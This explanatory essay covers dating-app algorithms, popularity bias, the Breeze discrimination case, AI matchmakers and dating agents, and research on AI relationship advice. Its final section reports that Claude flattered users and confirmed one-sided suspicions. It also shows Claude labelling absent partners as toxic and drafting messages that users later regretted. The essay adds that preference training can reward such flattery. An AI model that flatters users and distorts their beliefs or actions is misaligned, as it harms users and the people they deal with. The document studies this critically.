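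Alex Goldman, one of the interviewers, suggested asking 500 users whether they would join an unspecified experiment on their results, then explaining it afterwards. Rudder objected that such consent would not really be informed. Participants would have lacked an important detail, but they would have known that their results might be unusual, and they could have refused. OkCupid could also have tested its formula without deceiving anyone, by hiding the score from some pairs and checking whether those with a true score of 90% still talked more than those with a true score of 30%. This would have answered Rudder's worry that the algorithm was "garbage", though it would not have measured the power of suggestion.

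The possible harm is also in dispute. Goldman pointed out that OkCupid asked users whether anyone is ever obligated to have sex, and that a false 90% match score could hide a dangerous disagreement. Rudder thought the worst possible outcome was "a stale conversation", but he reported nothing about what happened when people met. Other users may have missed a good match because the site showed them a 30% score. The later correction would have helped them only if the other person was still interested.

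### Whether anyone can predict compatibility

OkCupid's "true" score was only the output of its own formula. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested whether questionnaires can predict attraction at all by studying 350 American students at speed-dating events. Each student completed a 30-minute questionnaire on personality, values and preferences, and a week or two later had about 12 four-minute dates. After each date, they rated their desire for the other person on a nine-point scale.

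The researchers divided each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5. Ben gives his dates 6 on average, so he is 1 point keener than average, and Anna receives 7 on average, so she is 2 points more popular than average. Ben's expected rating of Anna is therefore 8 (5 + 1 + 2). If he gives her 9, the extra point is his particular attraction to her. A matching service claims to find this particular attraction, since people can see for themselves that Anna is popular.

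A machine-learning model used more than 100 of the students' traits and preferences to predict each part of their attraction to one another. It explained up to 18% of the variation in how keen people were and up to 27% of the variation in how popular they were. For particular attraction, the best version explained about 1%, and nearly all the others did worse than always guessing the average. When the researchers trained the model on the students from 2005 and tested it on those from 2007, its predictions of particular attraction had almost no correlation with the real ratings (−0.06 for men and 0.02 for women).

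Particular attraction made up about 35% of all the variation, more than either of the other parts, so the method did not fail for lack of something to predict. It could explain 16–29% of particular attraction from what the students reported after a date, such as a feeling of chemistry, but a matching service has to make its prediction before the date.

The students were all about 20, so the study could not test whether matching by age or social background helps. Joel and colleagues also acknowledge that one person's attraction to a particular other might depend on many tiny effects, which would take many thousands of participants to find. A four-minute date also reveals little about long-term compatibility.

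In *Polar Similars*, Levy, Markell and Cerf seem to challenge the result. They analysed 421 million potential matches on the app Hinge, where one of them worked, and found that pairs who were similar in traits such as extroversion and height were more likely to exchange contact details. However, people exchange details largely on the basis of profiles and messages, whereas the students rated someone they had just met. Both findings can be correct if an app can predict who will agree to a date but not who will enjoy it.

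Evidence about lasting relationships is weaker. A 2009 study by eHarmony researchers found better marriages among couples the site had matched than among couples who had met by free choice. Sharabi notes that people who complete the site's long questionnaire may be more motivated to make a marriage work. For *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (2021), Eastwick, Joel and colleagues collected reports from 208 single people on 1,065 potential partners over seven months. The reports cover much more than first impressions, but participants described people already in their lives, so the study does not test what a service could predict about strangers.

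Belief in the algorithm may matter more than its accuracy. Sharabi (2021), in *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating*, surveyed online daters before and after a first date. Those who believed more strongly in compatibility matching reported better dates. This extends the OkCupid finding from messages to dates, but the study did not randomly assign people's beliefs. The belief may not have improved the dates, since optimistic people may be more likely both to trust algorithms and to enjoy dates. In March 2026, Sharabi called it "a myth that dating app algorithms know the secret to compatibility" (ASU News, *How dating app algorithms are changing the way people meet*, 2026). She thinks the algorithms mainly influence whom people meet.

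### Popular users and people nobody sees

If popularity is easier to predict than attraction between two particular people, an algorithm that looks for likely matches will tend to recommend popular people to everyone. Celdir, Cho and Hwang (2024), in *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, found this pattern on a large Asian service, where a user's chance of being recommended rose significantly with their average attractiveness rating. The study used three months of data on more than 240,000 users, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023).

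Small differences in popularity can become large differences in exposure. Suppose 25% of viewers like Carla's profile and 20% like Dina's. If an app has one place to fill and always picks the profile more likely to be liked, it will show Carla every time and never show Dina. Dina would have received 20 likes from 100 viewers, but she gets none and has no way of learning why.

Favouring popular users is also profitable, because they prompt others to send more likes and messages. In Celdir and colleagues' model of the service, giving everyone equal exposure substantially reduced revenue. It also led to fewer matches when users could easily assess incoming messages. Some bias may therefore help users as a group, provided that popular users do not become too selective to reply. These findings come from theory and simulation, but the bias itself appeared in the service's real data.

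Recommending a few people too often wastes everyone's time. If 1,000 people like the same woman in a week and she can answer 20 of them, each has at most a 2% chance of a reply. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) reports a large field experiment that limited how many likes or dates recommendations should bring any one person. The limit was loose, affecting only users with exceptionally high numbers, and it increased the number of dates after adjusting for such congestion. The overload came mainly from users who very often returned likes, and much less from general attractiveness, because a formula that rewards mutual interest sends everyone to the people most likely to say yes.

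The field experiment is compatible with Celdir and colleagues' model, since a loose limit is far from equal exposure. Other researchers build fairness into the goal. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) uses Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. If two users get 9 matches and 1 match, the sum is 10 and the product is 9. If they get 5 and 4, the sum falls to 9 but the product rises to 20, so Nash social welfare ranks the more equal result higher.

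A service may have a commercial reason to help less popular users. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) proposes a way of ranking people to keep as many users as possible on the service. In its simulations, matches make a user more likely to stay, but the effect levels off after a certain number, so one more match makes more difference to whether someone stays if they have two matches than if they have fifty. However, people who find a lasting partner usually leave, so the number of users who stay doesn't show how many found what they came for.

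### The Breeze decision

Popularity bias becomes a legal problem when it correlates with ethnicity. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly users, shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. In a survey, some users said they saw too little ethnic diversity, and Breeze's own check suggested that the app was less likely to show profiles of users with darker skin. Thomas Crul, an analyst at the company, suspected that the algorithm reinforced human prejudices, according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, whether it was allowed to correct the problem.

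The institute answered in September 2023 that Breeze was not only allowed but required to do so. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, set out its reasoning:

1. Users are free to prefer dates of a particular ethnicity, but a company may not discriminate in access to its service. An app that works much worse for one group gives that group less access.
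2. The algorithm had no information on ethnicity and could not see the photographs, so there was no direct discrimination.
3. It learned from profile texts and users' likes, and as a result showed people with darker skin less often. This was indirect discrimination, broadly the European equivalent of disparate impact in US law.
4. Correcting the algorithm would give those users a more equal position, not a privileged one. It therefore did not count as positive discrimination, which has to meet stricter conditions.

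The decision is advisory and rests on Breeze's own account. Nobody produced a statistical analysis of how large the disadvantage was. The institute also did not examine whether Breeze had an objective justification, which can make indirect discrimination lawful, so the app may not have broken the law. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have had such a justification if no other workable algorithm could arrange as many dates with less disadvantage.

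Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that Breeze's developers are taking action. But Breeze does not ask users about their ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether a correction has worked. The company also has to decide whether equality means equal exposure or equal results. Both are reasonable aims, but the app can't achieve both if, for example, viewers like 25% of the profiles they see in one group and 20% in another. Showing each profile 100 times would bring an average of 25 likes per profile in the first group and 20 in the second. To bring the second group's average up to 25, the app would have to show each of its profiles 125 times.

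### Can users just ignore the ranking?

OkCupid's users did not have to follow match scores. They could also search for themselves, and some commented that they had never paid attention to the percentage. This is a good defence of a score that appears beside a profile, but a user who ignores the score can still be affected by other people's belief in it. For example, a man who ignores a score of 30% may write to a woman who believes it and does not reply.

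Ignoring the order of profiles is much harder. If 10,000 people meet a user's criteria and an app shows her five a day, she will see at most 1,825 of them in a year, or about 18%. On apps without a daily limit, she can keep rejecting suggestions until she reaches the rest, but she cannot do this on Breeze. Tong, Hancock and Slatcher (2016), in *Online dating system design and relational decision making*, distinguish sites where users search for themselves, sites where an algorithm chooses, and sites that combine the two. Only the first and third let users look beyond the recommendations. AI matchmakers, which interview users and then select introductions for them, may leave even less to browse.

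Any service with many members must rank them somehow. Even an alphabetical list would favour people whose names start with A. Ranking can also help users choose well. Sharabi cites research in which people who saw more profiles searched for longer and made choices that fitted their own preferences less well. But the need for some order does not justify any particular one. The service still decides whether to aim for likes, dates or subscriptions, and how much exposure the most popular people get. Users rarely learn what it has decided, because most matching algorithms are trade secrets. Nor does anyone at the company judge whether a particular member should appear on someone's screen.

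Services could give users more control without abandoning ranking. Ben Berman, who co-created a game that demonstrates bias in dating apps, wants people to be able to delete their swiping history and start again, or to opt out of algorithmic matching. Celdir and colleagues call for services to tell users more about how their algorithms work. An app could also reserve one place in five for someone the algorithm would not have chosen. Users would miss some likely matches, but Dina would have a chance to be seen, and the service would gather evidence about people it had been leaving out.

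## AI matchmakers and agents that talk for their users

Most dating apps show users a long series of profiles and let them choose. In 2026 several services began to replace some of this browsing with AI matchmakers. Developers are building dating agents that write to matches for their users.

Dating app companies are looking for a new model because customers are leaving. Bumble had 3.2 million paying users in the second quarter, 16.4% fewer than a year earlier (Bumble, 2026). *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (Sataua, 2026) reports that downloads have fallen for six years in a row. Kathryn Coduto, who studies dating apps at Boston University, finds that users burn out on matches who never reply or who chat for weeks without meeting.

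### What Bumble, Tinder and Known have launched

Bumble announced its AI assistant, Bee, in March. According to The Next Web's *Bumble's AI assistant Bee will learn what you want from a relationship* (2026), Bee asks users by text or voice about their values, relationship goals and communication style. When it finds a compatible match, it notifies both people and summarises why they might suit each other. It does not write their messages (AI Magazine, 2026), so it is a matchmaker rather than a dating agent.

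Bumble's plans for Bee have changed several times. In May its chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, promised to retire the swipe, the gesture users make to accept or reject a profile. Engadget's *Bumble will replace swiping right with... something* reported that the change was due to reach some markets in the fourth quarter. In August Wolfe Herd told investors that "Bee is not replacing the swipe" and postponed the redesigned app to early 2027. The plan could change again, since two new chief executives will take over after a $1.3 billion sale that Bumble agreed to in October, as KSL's *Bumble swipes right on $1.3 billion go-private deal* reports.

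According to Bumble's help page, Bee was available in June only to a small group of invited members in New York, through a pilot called Dates. Members can leave Dates at any time and keep their ordinary profile. Leaving deletes a member's Dates conversations and potential matches, but Bumble's instructions don't cover any conclusions Bee has drawn about the member.

The women's advocacy group UltraViolet demands in its petition *Bumble* that Bumble make all such features strictly opt-in, citing reports that the company would switch Bee on by default. The pilot is voluntary, but Wolfe Herd now calls Bee "the intelligence under the hood". If Bumble used it to choose profiles throughout the app, users could no longer avoid it just by leaving Dates.

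Tinder has gone further with a feature called Chemistry, which offers a small batch of suggested matches each day. It reached the United States and Canada in March, according to International Business Times UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout*. Chemistry learns about users from questions and, if they agree, from the photos on their phone. Tinder's *Photo Insights*, a help page, explains how the photo scan works in the markets that have it:

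1. Software on the phone sorts the photos by quality and content, and finds those that show the user. The face data stay on the phone.
2. Tinder uploads some of the photos and shares them with an AI company, which looks for themes.
3. Tinder suggests photos, interests and topics for the user's profile. It also uses what it has learned to connect her with other people.
4. It deletes the uploaded photos unless she adds them to her profile.

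Users can skip the scan when they sign up, or later withdraw the app's access to their photos. But they seem to have less control than before over what Tinder infers. In June, Tinder promised that users could review each "Photo Insight" and decide whether to keep it before the company used it. By November, it promised only that they could choose what appeared on their profile. Tinder acknowledges that the themes may touch on religion or politics. A user could therefore keep her photos of a political rally off her profile and still have them influence whom she meets.

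A camera roll can also hold family pictures, sensitive documents and nude photos, as 404 Media's *Tinder Plans to Let AI Scan Your Camera Roll* points out. Many of the photos will show friends or former partners who have not agreed to the scan.

Known, a San Francisco startup, launched an app in February that relies on a voice interview. The Los Angeles Times describes how Marie Lansley talked to the AI for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, education and past relationships. Weeks later she received one match, with a written explanation of why the two might be compatible. He wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay the $15 that Known charged for a meeting. She could refuse the date, but the service depends on the interview, so anyone who objects to it has to use another app.

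Facebook Dating, the largest of these services, may be the least ambitious. Its AI assistant recommends people who meet criteria such as a shared hobby or a minimum height. The service is free, and about 1 million people in the United States and Canada use it every day.

### What users gain and lose

An AI matchmaker saves effort. It can also spare people some rejection by ruling out many unsuitable pairs before either person has shown interest. People can still decline an introduction, as Lansley did, and a refusal may hurt more if an AI has just described the two as compatible.

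How much effort an AI matchmaker saves depends on how well it predicts attraction. Liesel Sharabi, who advises the dating app Hily, told Sataua that with strong enough algorithms, a user could see five profiles and go on a date with one of the five people. If a woman would want to date 2% of the men who meet her basic criteria, five of them chosen at random would include at least one she wanted to date about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). For that to happen 80% of the time, each man would need a 28% chance of appealing to her, about 14 times the random rate. A date would also require the man to be interested in her.

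The poor results of questionnaires in Joel and colleagues' speed-dating study give reason to doubt Known's matching. A long interview may reveal more than a questionnaire, and Known's chief executive, Celeste Amadon, expects the matching to improve. Until it does, a user who receives few introductions may meet fewer people she likes.

She also can't see whom the matchmaker passed over. Some Breeze users, who saw a handful of profiles a day, noticed a lack of ethnic diversity, but someone who gets one introduction every few weeks could take years to notice such a pattern. The written explanation wouldn't help, because it describes what two people have in common, not why the system excluded everyone else. The explanation may even make users less critical, as OkCupid's inflated match scores may have done.

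Browsing also teaches people what they like, sometimes by showing them someone they would have ruled out in an interview. Business Standard's *Would you trust AI to help find 'the one'?* warns that an algorithm that finds people "like you" could cut users off from that variety. People who let a matchmaker choose for them may also get less practice in choosing, which would be a form of deskilling, though this is still conjecture. People have long found partners through relatives and paid matchmakers, and users of an AI matchmaker still decide whom to meet and whether to meet again.

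### Who wants to send an agent, and who wants to receive one

People seem to like AI less the closer it comes to the conversation itself. Sizov (2026), in *Половина самотніх людей у США негативно ставляться до використання штучного інтелекту*, reports on a survey of 1,000 people aged 18 to 39 by Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid. 47% of single people had a negative view of AI in romantic contexts, but about 64% could see how it might help them with dating. Match concluded that single people want help with the difficult parts but want to keep the human connection for themselves. The company sells AI features of the kind it asked about, so it had an interest in finding some demand.

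A dating agent messages matches on its user's behalf. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, August 2026) analyses a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love. The users saw mock-ups of such an agent, then answered questions about whether they would use one themselves and whether they would accept messages from someone else's.

Of these users, 40.7% were more willing to use an agent than to engage with one, and only 2.1% were more willing to engage with one. The rest gave equivalent answers to both questions, and most of them rejected both. The researchers identified a group, about a quarter of the sample, in which 98% wanted to try an agent or might try one, but only 10% would fully engage with an agent that contacted them.

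Leshchikova and colleagues estimated how often a willing sender would meet a willing receiver if such agents were available. They counted directed pairs, so Anna's agent writing to Ben is a different case from Ben's agent writing to Anna. They assumed random pairing and multiplied the average chance that a sender would use an agent by the average chance that a receiver would engage with it. The low estimate counts only people who gave the most positive answer, and the high estimate also counts each "might" as half a yes. The table shows the results for 100 directed pairs, with the last row worked out from the other two.

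| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses an agent | 38 | 50 |
| Sender uses an agent and receiver engages | 4 | 13 |
| Sender uses an agent and receiver does not engage | 34 | 37 |

The study's figure of 4–13% is the share of all pairs in which the sender would use an agent and the receiver would engage with it. In at least half of all pairs the sender would not use an agent, so the other 87–96% would not all involve an unwanted message. When an agent did write to someone, the receiver would engage only about 12–26% of the time. Women were less receptive than men. On the low estimate, they would engage with 8% of the agents that men sent, while men would engage with 13% of those that women sent.

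The survey measured what people said about mock-ups, and they may behave differently with a real agent. All the respondents were users of one platform who chose to take part, and about 91% answered in Russian. The two main questions also differed in wording. One described an agent that talks to a potential partner "while you are away", which may have made using an agent sound more convenient. Two of the four authors work for the company Fleamily, and the platform ran the survey for product research. The exact percentages may therefore not apply elsewhere, but small differences in wording can't easily explain a ratio of 19 to 1.

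### Consent on the receiving side

When Anna switches on a dating agent, she consents to its use and can set its tone, but Ben, the match it talks to, has not agreed to any of this. He may spend an evening telling the agent about his divorce, believing that Anna is reading. Even if she later reads every word, he has confided in a machine that he might have refused to talk to, and his messages have passed through a system he did not choose.

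Telling Ben at the start that he is talking to an agent would correct his false belief, and he could stop replying. But he would still have to spend time on the message. If agents made it effortless to write to hundreds of people, those who already receive the most messages would have to turn away many more.

Leshchikova and colleagues compare two ways to reduce unwanted contact. One is a reciprocity rule, which would let people use an agent only if they would probably engage with someone else's. This would exclude 65% of likely senders and roughly halve the number of successful contacts. The remaining agents would still write to people at random, so a given message would be no more welcome, even though the rule seems fair.

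The other option is to send agents only to the quarter of users who seem most receptive. This would raise the share of contacts that lead to engagement from 12% to 39% on the low estimate, and from 26% to 64% on the high one. Even on the high estimate, more than a third of contacts would fail. An agent would also still need Ben's permission, even if he seemed receptive.

The researchers therefore recommend a setting in which users specify whether they accept agents, and from whom. It would protect Ben best if it blocked all agents until he chose to accept them. Agents might then be able to contact few people, which would be bad for a company that wanted to sell agents. But the survey suggests that most of the people they couldn't contact don't want them to.

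No setting can protect people from agents they can't recognise, and users can already copy messages from an outside AI tool into a dating app. Suspicion alone can damage trust. In a 2019 study of Airbnb profiles, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people mistrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only when they believed humans had written some of the others. Dating apps now contain both kinds of profile. In interviews by Lennart Ante (2026), which Leshchikova and colleagues cite, people who had received AI-assisted messages from dates described a sense of "digital betrayal".

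AI help can also improve a conversation. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) found that people who used suggested replies in a chat wrote more positively, and that their partners saw them as more cooperative. But people rated a partner more negatively if they suspected them of using suggested replies. This gives senders a reason to hide their use of AI, and it means that someone who writes their own messages can lose a date because their polished writing is mistaken for AI.

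### Whether dating companies profit from success

A company that sells subscriptions loses a customer, and usually two, when a couple forms. "A success story for a dating app is ultimately deleting it," Coduto told Sataua. Amadon says companies have spent almost two decades designing dating apps "to not work".

Bumble's main app earns an average of $27.55 a month from each paying user. At that rate, someone who finds a partner after three months has paid about $83, and someone who is still looking after a year has paid about $331. The user who found a partner would be worth as much to Bumble only if their success brought in three more customers who each stayed for three months.

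This shows that an incentive exists, but not that any company withholds good matches. Users who meet nobody also leave, as Bumble has found, and couples who met on an app are good advertising for it. Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, argues that "better user experiences will drive better business results". As evidence, Match Group (2026) reports that Tinder had more daily users in September than a year earlier, the first such increase in three and a half years.

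Hinge is better evidence for Rascoff's argument, because it has long put less emphasis on swiping and more on conversation. Its revenue rose 22% and its paying users 17% in the second quarter, while Tinder's revenue fell slightly. A less addictive design can evidently be profitable. But revenue and daily use don't measure how many people found a partner, and daily use would fall if many did. A more convincing figure would be the share of users who leave because they have met someone, compared with the share who give up.

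Known charges $15 per date and earns nothing until people agree to meet, so it has no reason to keep them browsing. Amadon presents this as an incentive to find matches that people want. However, a user who went on ten disappointing first dates would bring in $150, while one who married their first match would bring in only $15. Known is therefore paid for introductions that look good enough to accept, and an AI can make them look good partly by writing a persuasive summary.

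AI features can also add to the conflict. Grindr, an app for LGBTQ+ people, is testing a subscription that uses AI to summarize chats and recommend profiles, and says some users are willing to pay $350 a month. A company that charges that much for better recommendations has less reason to improve the free ones.

### Rules on recommendations, intimate data and deception

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change those criteria, but most do not have to offer any. Only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must provide a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Tinder has roughly 50 million monthly users worldwide, so it is very unlikely to reach that threshold.

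The duty to explain does not apply to small companies, so a startup of Known's size could be exempt if it expanded to Europe. The act also defines a platform as a service that makes information available to the public. A matchmaker that shows each profile only to a few selected people could argue that it does not meet this definition, so the duty may be weakest for services whose users see the fewest profiles.

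The GDPR gives special protection to information about a person's sex life, sexual orientation, religion or political opinions, and a dating company generally needs explicit consent to use it. In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. A user who agrees to a camera-roll scan or an interview with Bee can consent only for herself. If Ben tells Anna's agent about his sexuality, the company needs a legal basis other than Anna's consent to use what he wrote.

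Article 22, which gave OQ rights against SCHUFA, probably doesn't help people whom a matchmaker overlooks, because they would have to show that a missed introduction affected them about as seriously as a refused loan. The EU's AI Act helps Ben more. It requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Ben can then end the conversation, but the Act doesn't let him refuse agents in advance.

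The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In March 2026, it alleged that OkCupid had violated its privacy policy in 2014 by giving an outside company access to nearly 3 million users' photos, along with location and other data. OkCupid and Match settled without paying a fine. The settlement prohibits them from misrepresenting how they collect and share data.

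The FTC has also acted against practices that keep customers paying. In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle claims that it had misled people about a subscription guarantee and made it hard to cancel. Such cases depend largely on a company misleading or obstructing its customers. The FTC has much less to object to if an app accurately describes how it scans photos or interviews users and lets them cancel easily, even if few people read the description before they agree.

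## Relationship advice from AI assistants

Many people now ask general-purpose AI assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT about their relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. The user asks, reads the answer and decides what to do, so the advice can affect the decision only through the user's judgment. An AI matchmaker, by contrast, chooses whom people meet, and a dating agent writes to people on its own.

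In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by the US company Anthropic. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a user in a difficult relationship who asks whether their partner is manipulative. The answer could do harm in three ways:

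- **Distorted beliefs.** Claude confirms the suspicion after hearing only one side, and the user's picture of the relationship becomes less accurate.
- **Distorted value judgments.** Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, although the user cares more about communication.
- **Distorted actions.** Claude drafts a confrontational message, and the user sends it as written and later regrets it.

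A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what really happened at home, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these results. They rated it on four levels, from none to severe. On the scale for actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. Following advice doesn't in itself count as disempowerment, since an adult may have good reasons to defer to someone else.

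### How software classified the conversations

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, software did the reading:

1. **Screening.** A small Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 remained, or 7%.
2. **Rating.** A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on the three measures. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.
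3. **Description.** The same model described what Claude and the user had done.
4. **Grouping.** Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, with illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, giving 350 labels across the seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. A model that always chose "mild" would also be within one level of every label except "severe", so the 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. In a separate test, the screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale.

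Fifty conversations are also too few to show how accurate the ratings are for events rarer than one in a thousand. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it had wrongly given this rating to 1 in 150 of the 110,000 conversations that passed the screening, about 730 of the 1,140 ratings would be wrong. It may also have missed severe cases, which would raise the true number. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

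### Rates by severity and subject

Anthropic's summary gives approximate rates for each level:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of any subject. Sharma and colleagues reported moderate or severe potential on at least one measure in about 8% of these conversations, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development. Anthropic's chart shows slightly higher rates, about 9.5% for relationships and 5.6% for health. The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of all conversations concerned software.

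If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them (0.076%) would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. One person's risk depends on what they talk about. If 8% of relationship conversations have moderate or severe potential, someone who has ten relationship conversations has a 57% chance that at least one will have it (1 − 0.92¹⁰), assuming that each carries the same independent risk. The risk is probably concentrated in fewer people, because the flagged conversations mostly involve users who repeatedly ask for guidance on emotional decisions.

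Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken an action that went against their values. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. Both rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude. However, the researchers had only a handful of confirmed cases to check the classifiers behind these rates.

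The rates may also differ for other assistants, which behave differently and attract different users. The researchers published their classifier instructions, so other companies could repeat the study. Claude has also changed since the study. About 62% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has released newer models.

### Verdicts on partners and scripts for messages

Distorted beliefs most often concerned what another person thought or felt. Some users asked Claude to interpret a glance, an emoji or the time between two texts, and Claude treated these as proof of love, sometimes giving a percentage. Claude agreed too readily with what users already suspected much more often than it made up facts, which was rare.

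Claude judged partners who were not in the conversation, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told users to leave or block them. The most common pattern involving users' actions was Claude writing complete scripts for them. Some users asked what to say before nearly every message to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the wording and emoji, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. These users returned for the next message, often for 50 to 100 exchanges. In health conversations, some users asked Claude's permission before eating or taking medicine.

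Claude didn't push these users into giving up control. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?" and seldom objected to the answer. People have long asked friends the same questions, and a blunt verdict is sometimes right. A woman whose partner controls her money and reads her messages may need to hear that this is abuse. But a controlling partner can also describe himself as the victim, and an assistant given only his account may agree with him. The classifier also has only one side of the story, so it cannot identify which verdicts were correct.

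The clearest evidence of harm comes from users who sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. In one group of about 50 cases, users wrote to partners, former partners or relatives and often regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Some of the recipients blocked them. These users had full control over whether to send the message, but it did not express what they wanted to say. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and kept those beliefs.

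### Why users' approval is a poor guide

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average for those who had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not discovered the mistake.

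Developers commonly use people's preferences to train a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to reward the assistant. If a man approves of an angry message the assistant suggests, and rates it before his girlfriend reads it, training rewards the advice whatever happens afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 made-up conversations that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and looked at which ones the model scored highest. Choosing answers by these scores barely changed the share that were disempowering. The grader in this test sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer that trained an assistant to score well with such a grader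 might get more disclaimers without better advice.

In the same feedback data, the share of flagged conversations rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out shortly before, but the increase has other possible explanations. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Complaints about basic errors may also have declined as Claude made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. The rate rose within the riskiest subjects too, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase.

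### Experiments on flattering advice

The Claude study can't show what users would have done without the advice, but experiments can compare people who receive different advice. Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI to excessively agree with or flatter users. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

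The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical AI, which gave eight replies. The table shows how the flattering version changed average answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

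| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also rated the flattering replies as 9–15% better, which fits the pattern in Claude's user feedback.

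These experiments did not include a neutral AI, so the differences could be because flattery made people more stubborn, criticism made them more apologetic, or both. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a participant who had done nothing wrong had no reason to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare a flattering AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results are compatible, but flattery alone may have less effect than the table suggests.

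The effects of flattery may build up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Over the three weeks, people with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral AI. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, which means a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattering group about 56% of the time. Both groups spent just as much time with other people. The effect is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another study needs to confirm it.

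### Evidence that AI advice can help

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that AI can improve how people handle a conflict. When participants in the imagined dilemmas wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. No group went without a reply, so it is unclear whether the critical reply was better than no advice. AI can correct beliefs as well as distort them. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

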